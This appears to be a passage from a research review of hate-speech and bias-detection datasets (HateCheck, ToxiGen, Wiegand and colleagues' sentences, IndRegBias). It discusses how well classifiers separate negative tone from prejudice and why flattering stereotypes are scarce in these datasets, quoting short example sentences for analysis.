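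Some of these contrasts separate tone from hate better than others. Changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants" makes it harmless, but a classifier that detected only negative tone would label both correctly. The tests of abuse against targets other than protected groups are more informative. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza", which are equally negative, though only the first is hateful. The counter-speech tests are useful for a different reason: their sentences quote or refer to hate in order to oppose it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) keeps both kinds of test for other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

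Wang and Song's 2026 results show that HateCheck is no longer hard for recent language models, but smaller systems such as Qwen3Guard still make many errors on the sentences that Sabadin and colleagues selected from it.

The other classifier scores in this section come from models released by 2022, and Perspective is about to close. The scores show what those models learned from particular datasets, but they are weak evidence of how well a current language model would do. Running one on Wiegand and colleagues' sentences would be an easy way to test whether it can recognise negative text that contains no prejudice.

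### The shortage of flattering stereotypes

Most of these datasets contain few flattering stereotypes, or label them harmless. Wiegand and colleagues read 200 posts from Social Bias Frames that were abusive but contained no abusive words. None was positive or neutral, so they chose to collect only negative sentences. By the rule of three, this result suggests that positive and neutral posts make up less than about 1.5% of the dataset's abusive posts without abusive words. The sample included only posts that annotators had already considered abusive, so it doesn't show that friendly prejudice is rare elsewhere.

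Labels that are reasonable for detecting abuse or hate speech can also teach a bias detector to overlook prejudice expressed as praise. Wiegand and colleagues cite "Jews are industrious" as an example of non-abusive text from DynaHate, although the sentence generalises about a group. HateCheck counts positive statements about protected groups as non-hateful.

For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues asked raters whether each of 9,752 statements expressed a positive stereotype, giving "all asians are good at math" as the example, and separately whether it was harmful. Researchers could select the statements with a positive stereotype and check how many a bias detector misses, though GPT-3 generated these statements.

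IndRegBias, the 2026 dataset about Indian regions, contains flattering stereotypes that people wrote themselves, but someone would have to pick them out of the about 3,800 comments rated mild.
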